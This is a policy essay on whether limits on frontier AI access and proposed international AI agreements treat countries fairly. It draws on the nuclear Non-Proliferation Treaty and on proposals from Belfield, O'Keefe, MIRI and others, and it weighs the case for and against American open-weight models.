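The most developed proposal of this kind is by Rudra Chaudhuri, vice president of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. In *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, published on 18 May, Chaudhuri (2026) foresaw that Washington might license access to the best models. He expected treaty allies such as Japan and Britain to get access first, partly because many of them already have procedures for handling controlled American technology. India is not a treaty ally, so he proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor", in which the Indian and American governments and the companies would agree on the assurances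 India must give in return for legal access.

Chaudhuri cites the nuclear deal of 2005–2008 to show how much work it takes to get protected technology to India, and says a push from the White House finally succeeded in such cases. He also thinks India's market gives it leverage. Microsoft and Google had together invested more than $30 billion in India in eight months, and he warns that New Delhi will probably make market access harder if Indians cannot use the best American models. In May he thought India had few alternatives, with comparable Chinese models perhaps 7 to 18 months behind. The release of Kimi K3 two months later probably improved India's position, but Chaudhuri's concern about running Chinese systems in a country that has a contested border with China still applies.

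The corridor would settle India's complaint by making an exception for India. The 2008 nuclear waiver did the same and gave Pakistan a grievance, and Bangladesh or Kenya could reasonably ask why it had no corridor. The waiver needed the consent of the whole Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the corridor would need only the agreement of Washington, India and a few companies. That would make it easier to get, and just as easy for a later president to revoke.

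### China's charge of a double standard

On 27 July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce made the clearest official accusation of a double standard. American officials had accused Chinese companies of stealing technology through distillation and threatened them with sanctions. A ministry spokesperson replied that the threats lacked evidence and legal backing and "effectively amount to a double standard", because many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own training (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, translated by Georgetown University's CSET).

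The ministry argued both that Chinese companies did not depend on distillation and that everyone does it. The second argument has some support. Asia Times cites a commentary on the Chinese site Guancha about Inkling, the first model from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Its developers used DeepSeek's architecture and trained it partly on data generated by another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5. But DeepSeek and Moonshot published those models for others to build on, while American developers of closed models generally forbid customers to train rival models on their outputs. Washington could fairly treat these cases differently if it could prove that Moonshot broke such terms.

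Chinese leaders usually put the complaint more generally. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that technological monopoly and restrictions would make AI an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to Parwaz Radio's *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens*. A year later in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He spoke of preventing a "new historical injustice" in AI and urged more open source, but did not name the United States.

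This language predates the June order. Three days earlier, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "overstretching" national security after the Pentagon listed several Chinese technology companies as military-related (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop groundless suppression of Chinese firms* (2026)). Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, later compared the order to Cold War tactics and called the use of export controls on AI naive and futile.

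China also uses lists of its own. On 22 June it announced export and procurement restrictions on 56 American entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), a law firm's advisory, describes this as a likely response to the Pentagon list. Retaliating is easier to defend than imposing restrictions first, but it makes Beijing less credible as an opponent of restrictions in general.

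### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries also signed an agreement with China to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia and Pakistan also signed, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Togo and Tanzania, followed at the end of the month (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). According to the blogger Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), China ratified the agreement in November, when its Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

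Li proposed WAICO in July 2025, several months before Pax Silica existed and almost a year before the June order, so those 38 signatures are not clearly a reaction to either. The consultant George Chen, quoted in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), did say WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. American chip controls were in place before Li's proposal and may have encouraged China to make it.

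The members also had other reasons to join. In his speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional AI centres, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Brazil and Indonesia signed four months before Washington singled them out in its November rule on chips, so they can't have signed because of that rule. Joining also doesn't require members to stop working with the United States.

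China has its own reasons to run such a body. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina project, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and WAICO as a way to push developing countries towards that technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful, but thinks this offer is more attractive than most.

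Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, mentions media reports that Beijing might also restrict access to Chinese open models, out of concern about safety or leaking know-how. Schaefer expected tighter rules on what Chinese developers may release. If Beijing restricted access, its complaints about monopoly would lose much of their force, and countries that had chosen Chinese models to avoid an American cut-off could lose access to later versions too.

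### New Delhi and Geneva

Most developing countries have made their case in large meetings. At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, 90 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on AI, together with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. They recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy" AI (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

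Less than four months later, Washington cut off foreign access to two leading models. A critic who called this a broken promise would have little text to cite, because the governments only "took note" of a charter on spreading AI more widely, which they described as voluntary and non-binding. Article VI of the nuclear treaty, by contrast, does contain an undertaking, though a vague one. Modi had hosted the summit and mentioned it in his G7 speech, but even he did not cite the declaration's words on access.

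Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China (2026), a bloc that includes most African and Latin American governments. It said that computing power, data, models and expertise were highly concentrated, and that governance could not succeed if "shaped only by those who already possess the greatest technological capabilities". The bloc asked for technology transfer, voluntary funding and room for its members to set their own policies. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, also rejected leaving AI governance to "a handful of large economies alone".

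Uruguay named no country and did not mention the June order, which had ended for most users five days earlier. Its complaint would apply almost as well to China's large laboratories as to America's. The bloc mainly asked for the capacity to build and govern AI, which goes well beyond access to someone else's model. That would be hard to reconcile with a later request that its members stay away from frontier AI.

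### Unequal rules, selective enforcement and broken promises

| Complaint | Who made it | Type of unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| The June order treated partners like everyone else | European Commission, France | Unequal rule |
| Access to frontier models should be broad | India | Unequal rule, by implication |
| Washington threatens Chinese firms for a practice American firms share | China | Selective enforcement |
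| Washington stretches national security to restrict Chinese firms | China | Unequal rule and selective enforcement |
| A few countries hold most of the capability | Group of 77 and China | Unequal starting position, with no American rule at issue |

Complaints about broken promises, the main grievance in the nuclear case, are almost absent here because the United States has promised other countries very little about AI. The nearest thing to a promise is the AI Action Plan's goal, quoted by Bertuzzi, of ensuring that America's allies build on American technology. Allies who took it seriously had reason to feel misled in June, but the plan stated a national policy goal and made no commitment to them.

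The complaints also conflict. Europe wants Washington to distinguish between friends and rivals, and China objects to that distinction. A trusted-partner scheme could satisfy Brussels and perhaps New Delhi, but it would give Beijing another example of an exclusive American bloc.

### Does anyone object to American open models?

The closest thing to an objection comes from Chinese state media. In September the US Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) called this "blatant double standards". But the newspaper was criticising the warnings about Chinese models, not American companies for publishing theirs, and it recommended more collaboration on open source.

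The China Daily editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) found a different contradiction in the August testing framework. It argued that American politicians call Chinese AI dangerous while Washington exempts Chinese open models from safety tests so that American companies can use and distil them. That is a fair point about consistency, but the editorial does not call for the tests, and it expresses concern that openness helps China's competitors.

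Foreign governments have good reason to welcome American open models. Washington cannot revoke them, which addresses much of the complaint about the June order, although the best American models are closed. Washington also has not yet asked other countries to forgo frontier AI, so its open releases do not contradict any such request. The lack of objections is therefore poor evidence of how governments would react if Washington did ask.

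### Have governments withheld cooperation?

Europe and India asked for more cooperation after the order. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that G7 leaders agreed at the same summit to work on common standards for assessing AI models, and that the other members intend to reduce their dependence on the United States while working with it. China's Commerce Ministry ended its double-standard statement by asking for more dialogue on AI, and in November Xi agreed with Trump on minimum guardrails. China did restrict trade with 56 American entities, but it had an ordinary motive for retaliating, since the Pentagon had just listed some of China's largest companies.

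The more likely harm is gradual. If India has its own models, or Chinese ones it can run without permission, it loses less by refusing an American request later. Macron's extra funding would have the same effect. These efforts are only partly a response to unfairness. The Commission had announced plans for homegrown AI before the June order, according to Newsday.

India offers a rough test of whether unequal treatment was the motive, because Washington removed part of the inequality when it restored access to Fable 5. Indian officials still kept building their fallback, and told Gupta that domestic capability could no longer depend on outside approval. Some of the grievance remained because Mythos 5 was still off limits. But the officials seem to have been reacting mostly to learning that Washington could cut them off, and equal treatment in future would not undo that.

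## How do proposed AI agreements deal with unequal treatment?

The United States has not offered other governments a treaty on frontier AI, but researchers have proposed several agreements. All of them would give some states more power than others, and only one would make the leading states stop training larger models.

Two of the proposals rely on controlling the supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the newest AI chips only if an international agency found that it regulated frontier AI properly. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines chip controls with common safety rules and a duty to share AI's benefits. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares several ways of governing new technologies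 and proposes one called "NPT+". According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), NPT+ would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use, and include some way of sharing the benefits.

The other proposals respond mainly to the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, while the great powers deter one another with threats of sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wants to ban large training runs everywhere. Its most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial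 Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

| Proposal | Who gives up what | Who keeps what | What they get in return | If leading states break their side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Importers accept inspected safety rules | Suppliers keep control of the newest chips | Permission to buy those chips | Loss of chip imports |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Members accept common safety rules, and non-members go without high-risk AI | The United States and its allies keep control of the chip supply | Access to models, computing power, help with skills, or cash | Expulsion, with loss of chips and models |
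| NPT+, from Emery-Xu and colleagues | States outside a limited group forgo advanced AI | The limited group keeps it | A share of the benefits | Others can appeal to norms of use |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Terrorists and rogue states lose chips and dangerous models | Major powers keep theirs | Less risk of AI-assisted terrorism | Sabotage by rivals |
| MIRI's draft, from Scher and colleagues | All members stop large training runs | All keep existing models, and the United States and China hold vetoes | Protection from superintelligence, and supervised use of AI | Penalties the accused can veto, or action by other members |

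### Chips as reward and penalty

Belfield modelled his agreement on Article III of the NPT, which ties nuclear exports to inspections. A country that wanted the newest chips would regulate its largest training runs, track its chips and let the agency check. If it stopped complying, suppliers would stop selling to it, and newer generations of chips would make its existing ones uncompetitive within a few years. The controls would also be narrow, since Belfield and his co-authors estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made are of this kind.

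Supplier states would have to follow the same safety rules, but the penalty would hardly threaten them. Kenya would lose its chips if its regulator were lax, while somebody would have to cut off the United States to punish it for the same failure. Taiwan could do so in theory, since it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it relies on Washington for its defence.

Belfield accepts that critics may complain of an unfair divide, as they do about the nuclear treaty, and expects that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent the limits. In answer to the objection about China, he points out that American controls already deny it advanced chips, whereas his agreement would offer a way to regain access. That improves on an unconditional ban, but he thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, so China would have to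 satisfy inspectors from a body in which it had no say. He also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a joint project, which would concentrate the capability further. He argues that this would be more legitimate than a project run by one country or company, and it probably would be, at least to the allies.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, the states that gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes for the rest, especially members in the Global South. Recipients would take the lead in deciding what they needed, which might be subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or money. O'Keefe wants the benefits to be generous because some people in developing countries think similar nuclear programmes fell short, and because China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions. But he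 doesn't set an amount or a date. Without either, a leading state could be about as slow to share the benefits as the nuclear powers have been to meet their disarmament duty under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

O'Keefe's agreement would rely on international inspectors, on members reviewing one another, and on pressure from influential members such as the United States. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion. O'Keefe recognises that governments may be lenient towards their own leading companies, and suggests that allies may want procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Allies would need such procedures because the United States would be both the main enforcer and the member that expulsion would hurt least.

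NPT+ would somewhat restrain the states that keep advanced AI by setting norms for how they use it. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, does not restrict how the five nuclear powers use their weapons. Breaking a norm can embarrass a government, but norms give other states nothing to withhold in response. Hatz, citing Emery-Xu and colleagues, also warns that any agreement built around a club of advanced states risks worsening global inequality.

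### Great powers and rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* avoids much of the fairness problem by concentrating on terrorists. Few governments would see a double standard in a rule that stopped terrorists from buying chips. The paper compares its plan to the NPT, which it says united powers to keep bomb material from terrorists. However, the NPT mainly restricts states, which is why so many states complain about it.

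*Superintelligence Strategy* envisages that "responsible states" would hold AI models capable of helping to make weapons and rogue states would not. Somebody would have to decide which countries were responsible. If Washington decided, Iran would allege selective enforcement, as it does about nuclear inspections, and some governments with better records might agree.

One part of the plan would apply to everyone. Governments would agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model with the abilities of an expert virologist, because terrorists could use it to make a biological weapon. This would restrain American and Chinese developers more than most, since they are most likely to build such a model.

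*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes how the great powers would restrain one another without a treaty. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence should expect rivals to hack its data centres or, in the extreme, bomb them. No state would have to sign an unequal promise, but only states able to carry out such attacks would be protected. Brazil, unlike China, could not plausibly threaten an American data centre. The paper offers countries like Brazil little beyond a mention of "negotiated benefit-sharing" if governments one day develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

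### The same cap for every country

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, comes closest to equal restraint. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. The ban would start below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, so every leading developer would have to stop training at that scale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead.

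Members would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Smaller clusters would take even longer, so they could safely stay outside the system.

The cap would be the same for all, but countries would start from different positions. Models trained before the agreement could stay in use, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. A country without such a model could not train one. This resembles the nuclear treaty's 1967 cut-off date, although the advantage would be smaller because many of these models are already public, and a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would stop their owners from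 improving them much.

The power to run the agreement is much less equal. MIRI has published two versions, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) and the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues. The two versions set up very different institutions.

| Question | Book website | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | Fifteen states, including the UN Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China at first |
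| How does it decide? | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Who can approve a surprise inspection? | A majority of the council | Both council members |
| Who approves medium-sized training runs? | The agency, with silence for 30 days normally counting as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Who can block an amendment? | Any member of the treaty | Any member of the council |
| Who pays? | All members | Council members |

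Under the November draft, the United States or China could veto a surprise inspection of its own data centres. The two countries would rely on monitoring each other, and the agreement's technical body would share all its information with both. Other members could raise a concern, but they could not force an inspection or change the rules.

The draft lets any member take "protective actions" against a state that it has credible evidence is building superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Indonesia could in principle use this provision against the United States, but in practice only a few countries could do so, while the United States could use it against almost anyone. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 as a precedent, which will not reassure governments that already regard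 those strikes as a double standard.

MIRI defends its proposed two-member council as a reflection of where power lies, and argues that an agreement with fewer decision-makers can adapt faster. No ban would work without the United States and China, so MIRI may well be right to put them first. The council could also admit more members. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the text an example of an agreement and leaves the council's final membership to negotiators. But Brazil and India object to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's special status for five countries, and the proposed council would start with only two.

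### The warning from 1946

The United States proposed an agreement of this kind in 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and carried out all dangerous nuclear work. Eventually no country, including the United States, would have had bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

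In a 2025 study that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not consider an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

The Baruch Plan would eventually have treated countries equally, but the United States would have disposed of its bombs only once the control system was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and do without a bomb. If the system had broken down halfway, only the United States would have had bombs. The plan also denied the Soviet Union, like every other country, a veto over punishment, at a time when the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN. MIRI's draft would give China such a veto.

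A fairer plan might have failed anyway. In their history of the episode, which Hatz also covers, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the fading of early support to Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

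The Baruch Plan treated the United States and the Soviet Union, the two states whose agreement mattered most, unequally, and it failed. The NPT treated those two alike but was unequal towards nearly everyone else, and it has lasted for more than fifty years. So an AI agreement that China considers unfair is much more likely to fail than one that only countries like Brazil consider unfair. China might consider Belfield's and O'Keefe's plans unfair, although they could begin without its consent because American allies control so much of the chip supply. MIRI's November draft might instead seem unfair to countries like Brazil.

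### What scholars take from the nuclear comparison

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She sorted them into four areas: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Fairness between states comes up in the works on the Baruch Plan and on clubs of advanced countries, but it is not one of the four areas.

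Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, many authors have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency and concluded that a direct copy would not work because software is harder to monitor than uranium, a conclusion Hatz counts as a useful lesson.

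This is a good reason to study the nuclear case but a weaker reason to copy its terms. Her search also favoured works that find the comparison helpful, because she left out those that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case. Work by a sceptic who thought the analogy misleading and had nothing else to propose would not appear among the 43. None of this shows which terms would make an unequal agreement more acceptable, so the possible remedies have to be judged on their own merits.

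### One threshold for everyone

A single threshold for all countries removes the most obvious complaint, that Americans may train models which Indians may not. Ideally the threshold would apply to what a model can do, as Scher and colleagues would also prefer. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the amount of computing used in training instead.

That limit becomes less strict as methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a cap allows C operations, then after t years a model trained at the cap would be as capable as one that originally needed

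C × 3ᵗ

operations. After three years the cap would in effect be 27 times looser. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, and lets officials change the cap. Whoever controls those changes controls how much AI every country may have, so an equal threshold can still leave a dispute about unequal power.

An equal threshold would also affect countries differently, since the United States would lose its lead and Kenya the chance to catch up. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a voluntary halt would hold, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking.

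### Who goes first

The leading state would answer the double-standard charge most convincingly by restraining itself before asking anything of others. But an American president who went first could lose the lead without persuading anyone to follow. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest competitor might need a couple of years.

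Simultaneous restraint is safer for the leaders, but before stopping, each side needs a way to check on the other. MIRI sketches a gradual path in which the United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Later they would exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other of large training runs. Other countries would join over time.

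This would give the two leaders something to show before they asked others for restraint. But they could keep training larger models throughout these early stages, and other governments might reasonably see the exchanges as a substitute for restraint. The authors also warn that delay would put more chips in more places and make a ban harder to verify.

### Dates and quantities

Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, but an AI agreement could easily include deadlines. MIRI's draft gives members 120 days to move their large chip clusters into declared facilities and requires them to update their records at least every 90 days after that. Any government could see whether the United States had met the first deadline. The benefits O'Keefe proposes could be just as definite if the leading states promised a fixed amount of money or computing time each year.

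Leading states tend to resist exact promises, as the United States did over Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because other states can catch violations. Exact promises can also lose their value. For example, a fixed number of today's chips will be worth much less in three years. And a government can meet the measurable part of a duty while missing its purpose. Negotiators finished the nuclear test ban treaty on time, but it has never taken effect.

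Other members could make their own restraint conditional on the leaders meeting their deadlines. If the United States missed a payment, for example, they could suspend some of their obligations. That would give them leverage, but a budget dispute in Congress could then weaken controls on dangerous AI around the world.

### Access that nobody can switch off

The United States cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026, which gives other governments good reason to discount a promise of access that Washington can revoke. Some proposed controls would give suppliers more ways to revoke access. Belfield describes chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate and slow down or stop without it. He intends this as a defence against smuggling, but whoever issues the certificates could also withhold them from a customer that had done nothing wrong.

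Suppliers could instead hand over chips without such a lock, or give a government its own copy of a model. But the recipient could then leave the agreement and keep what it had received. O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefits could destabilise the agreement in this way, and wants benefits to empower recipients while remaining "robust to their defection". It is hard to see how any benefit could fully satisfy both conditions. A copy of a model would also go out of date, so the recipient would still depend on the supplier for newer models.

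Shared control might be a tolerable compromise. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's chip clusters, and licences that several countries would have to approve. If the United States could lose its computing power by the same procedure as India, India would have less reason to object. But if each holder could use the switch alone, as in the US-China version, each additional holder would make it more likely that a hospital loses its AI system because of a dispute between other countries. Requiring the holders to agree would reduce that risk, but it would also make it harder to stop a real violator.

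### An expiry date

Dissatisfied members would have even less leverage under MIRI's draft agreement than they have under the NPT. Non-nuclear-weapon states lost much of their leverage in 1995, when they agreed to make the NPT permanent. MIRI's agreement would be permanent from the start. The council would invite all members to a review conference every three years, but only the council could change the agreement. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face protective actions afterwards.

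If the agreement expired unless members renewed it, the leading states would have to seek renewal and could expect questions about what they had done in the meantime. But a leading state could also let the agreement lapse, as happened to New START in February 2026. As the expiry date approached, each side would have reason to stockpile chips and prepare large training runs in case the other did. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, even a short gap could be disastrous.

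A safer version would let only the privileges expire. The cap on training would stay in force, but the American and Chinese vetoes, or the suppliers' control over chip exports, would end after perhaps ten years unless the other members voted to extend them. But the leading states would have to accept this at the outset, and a country about to lose its veto could threaten to leave.

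## Would promoting open models make a request for restraint less legitimate?

The answer depends mostly on which models American companies publish and what Washington asks other countries to give up. Few governments would see a contradiction if American companies published small models while Washington asked every country, including the United States, to stop training very large ones. Washington would find it much harder to justify asking Brazil not to build one of the world's most capable models while American companies were publishing theirs. It has made neither request, so any answer is a forecast.

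### Three policies

Under closed denial, American companies would keep frontier models to themselves and the government would stop other countries from getting them. The June 2026 order briefly did something like this. Closed denial is the closest match to the NPT. Other governments could call it unequal, but they couldn't accuse Washington of spreading the technology it wanted to contain.

Under publish-and-forbid, American companies would release the weights of leading models while Washington asked other countries not to train or publish comparable ones. The NPT has no counterpart to this, which would require a nuclear power to hand out working bombs and then ask the recipients not to build bomb factories. Countries that accepted publish-and-forbid would get the capability but give up the industry that produces it and any say over the next version.

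Staged release means publishing weaker models and keeping the frontier closed. It resembles Article IV of the NPT, under which nuclear powers help others with reactors but not with bombs. American practice is already nearest to this, though nobody designed it as a bargain. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026, about six months behind the best closed models, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

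The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes regular staged releases in exchange for an exemption from antitrust law. The leading laboratories want Congress to grant the exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. Laboratories that used it would have to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk tests.

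### The charge of hypocrisy

Releasing frontier models openly while asking other countries not to develop their own is the policy most vulnerable to the charge of a double standard. A request for restraint has to be justified by the technology's danger, and if frontier AI is too dangerous for Indonesia to develop, Indonesian officials can ask why an American company published it online. The five nuclear powers haven't faced this objection, because their critics accuse them of keeping their weapons but accept that they consider the weapons dangerous.

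The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, would support the Indonesian officials on the facts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users or ban the dangerous ones. AISI concludes that open release of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

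Washington would also have a commercial interest in the rule. The 2025 AI Action Plan expresses the hope that American open models will become global standards, and a ban on comparable foreign models would protect that position. A country that ran its tax office and hospitals on American models, and had promised not to train its own, would depend on American companies for every improvement.

In *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, an opinion article in China's Global Times, Su (2026) described a "deep contradiction" between American companies that want openness and a government that wants containment. Su quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that AI will "be built by every country". Su was arguing for more openness, but a foreign minister could use the same quotation to refuse an American request for restraint.

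The hypocrisy charge is much weaker against staged release. If the United States asked others not to publish models above a certain level of capability, and American companies published only models below it, the United States would be following its own rule. Other governments could still object that Americans kept better models for themselves. But they would make the same complaint about closed denial, and publishing the weaker models would, if anything, soften it.

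### The case that open models help

Open release lets people in other countries keep and adapt a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the examples of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal.

Open release also avoids the weakness of Article VI, because a company that publishes a model has already delivered.

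Some models are too dangerous to share openly, however generous the motive. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, Dario Amodei accepts that open models help defenders as well as attackers, but sees a severe imbalance in biology, where a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years even in the best case. The Kenyan government has as much reason to fear this as the US government, so it might not see the release of such a model as a favour.

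In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues for openness on different grounds, saying that strong American open models would make it easier to agree on joint safety rules with China. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If only China had strong open models, an American proposal for joint rules on them would restrict only Chinese companies, and Beijing might see it as "a pretext for kneecapping China's AI industry". If both countries had such models, they would be making comparable commitments.

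He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety. He also suggests that the leading closed labs sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs. The United States could then spread better safeguards around the world through its own releases, and share the methods with China much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

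Hedlin is right that a state is more credible when a rule would burden its own companies. The nuclear powers have rarely been in that position when asking for stricter inspections. His condition is now partly met, because Ergo appeared two months after he wrote. Ergo scores 323 on the index Raschka uses, compared with 337 for the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot.

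But the symmetry is incomplete, because the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368 and is closed. A rule that covered only open-weight models would restrict China's best-known products but not America's best model, so Beijing could still call it a pretext. Washington would do better to propose one standard for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, as Amodei has suggested. Beijing might also see a programme worth tens of billions of dollars and meant to win the open-weight market from China more as competition than as preparation for a joint agreement.

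Chinese developers have already taken precautions with their open models without waiting for an American example. Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. These steps suggest some common ground already exists, though the safeguards look weak. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI later had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

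Matching commitments by the United States and China would also do little for countries that make no frontier models. Kenya, for example, would have no comparable commitment to offer, and two powerful states would still be telling it what not to build. Hedlin's argument is about the terms between the leaders, but the nuclear precedent mostly concerns other countries.

### Where nuclear weapons are a poor guide

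Both sides of this argument borrow from the nuclear case, and AI differs from it in ways that help and hurt each of them.

Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that inspectors can detect tiny amounts of the plutonium or enriched uranium that any country needs to build a nuclear bomb. Model weights are a file that anyone can copy, and nobody can count the copies. A country whose companies have published a dangerous model therefore cannot undo the release, whereas a nuclear power accused of hypocrisy can dismantle warheads. This makes the hypocrisy charge more serious for the open release of a frontier model than for almost anything the nuclear powers do.

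Because an open release can't be undone, recipients can trust it more, but it gives Washington no bargaining leverage. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes nuclear controls as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them. Once a country has downloaded a model, Washington can no longer withhold it to secure restraint.

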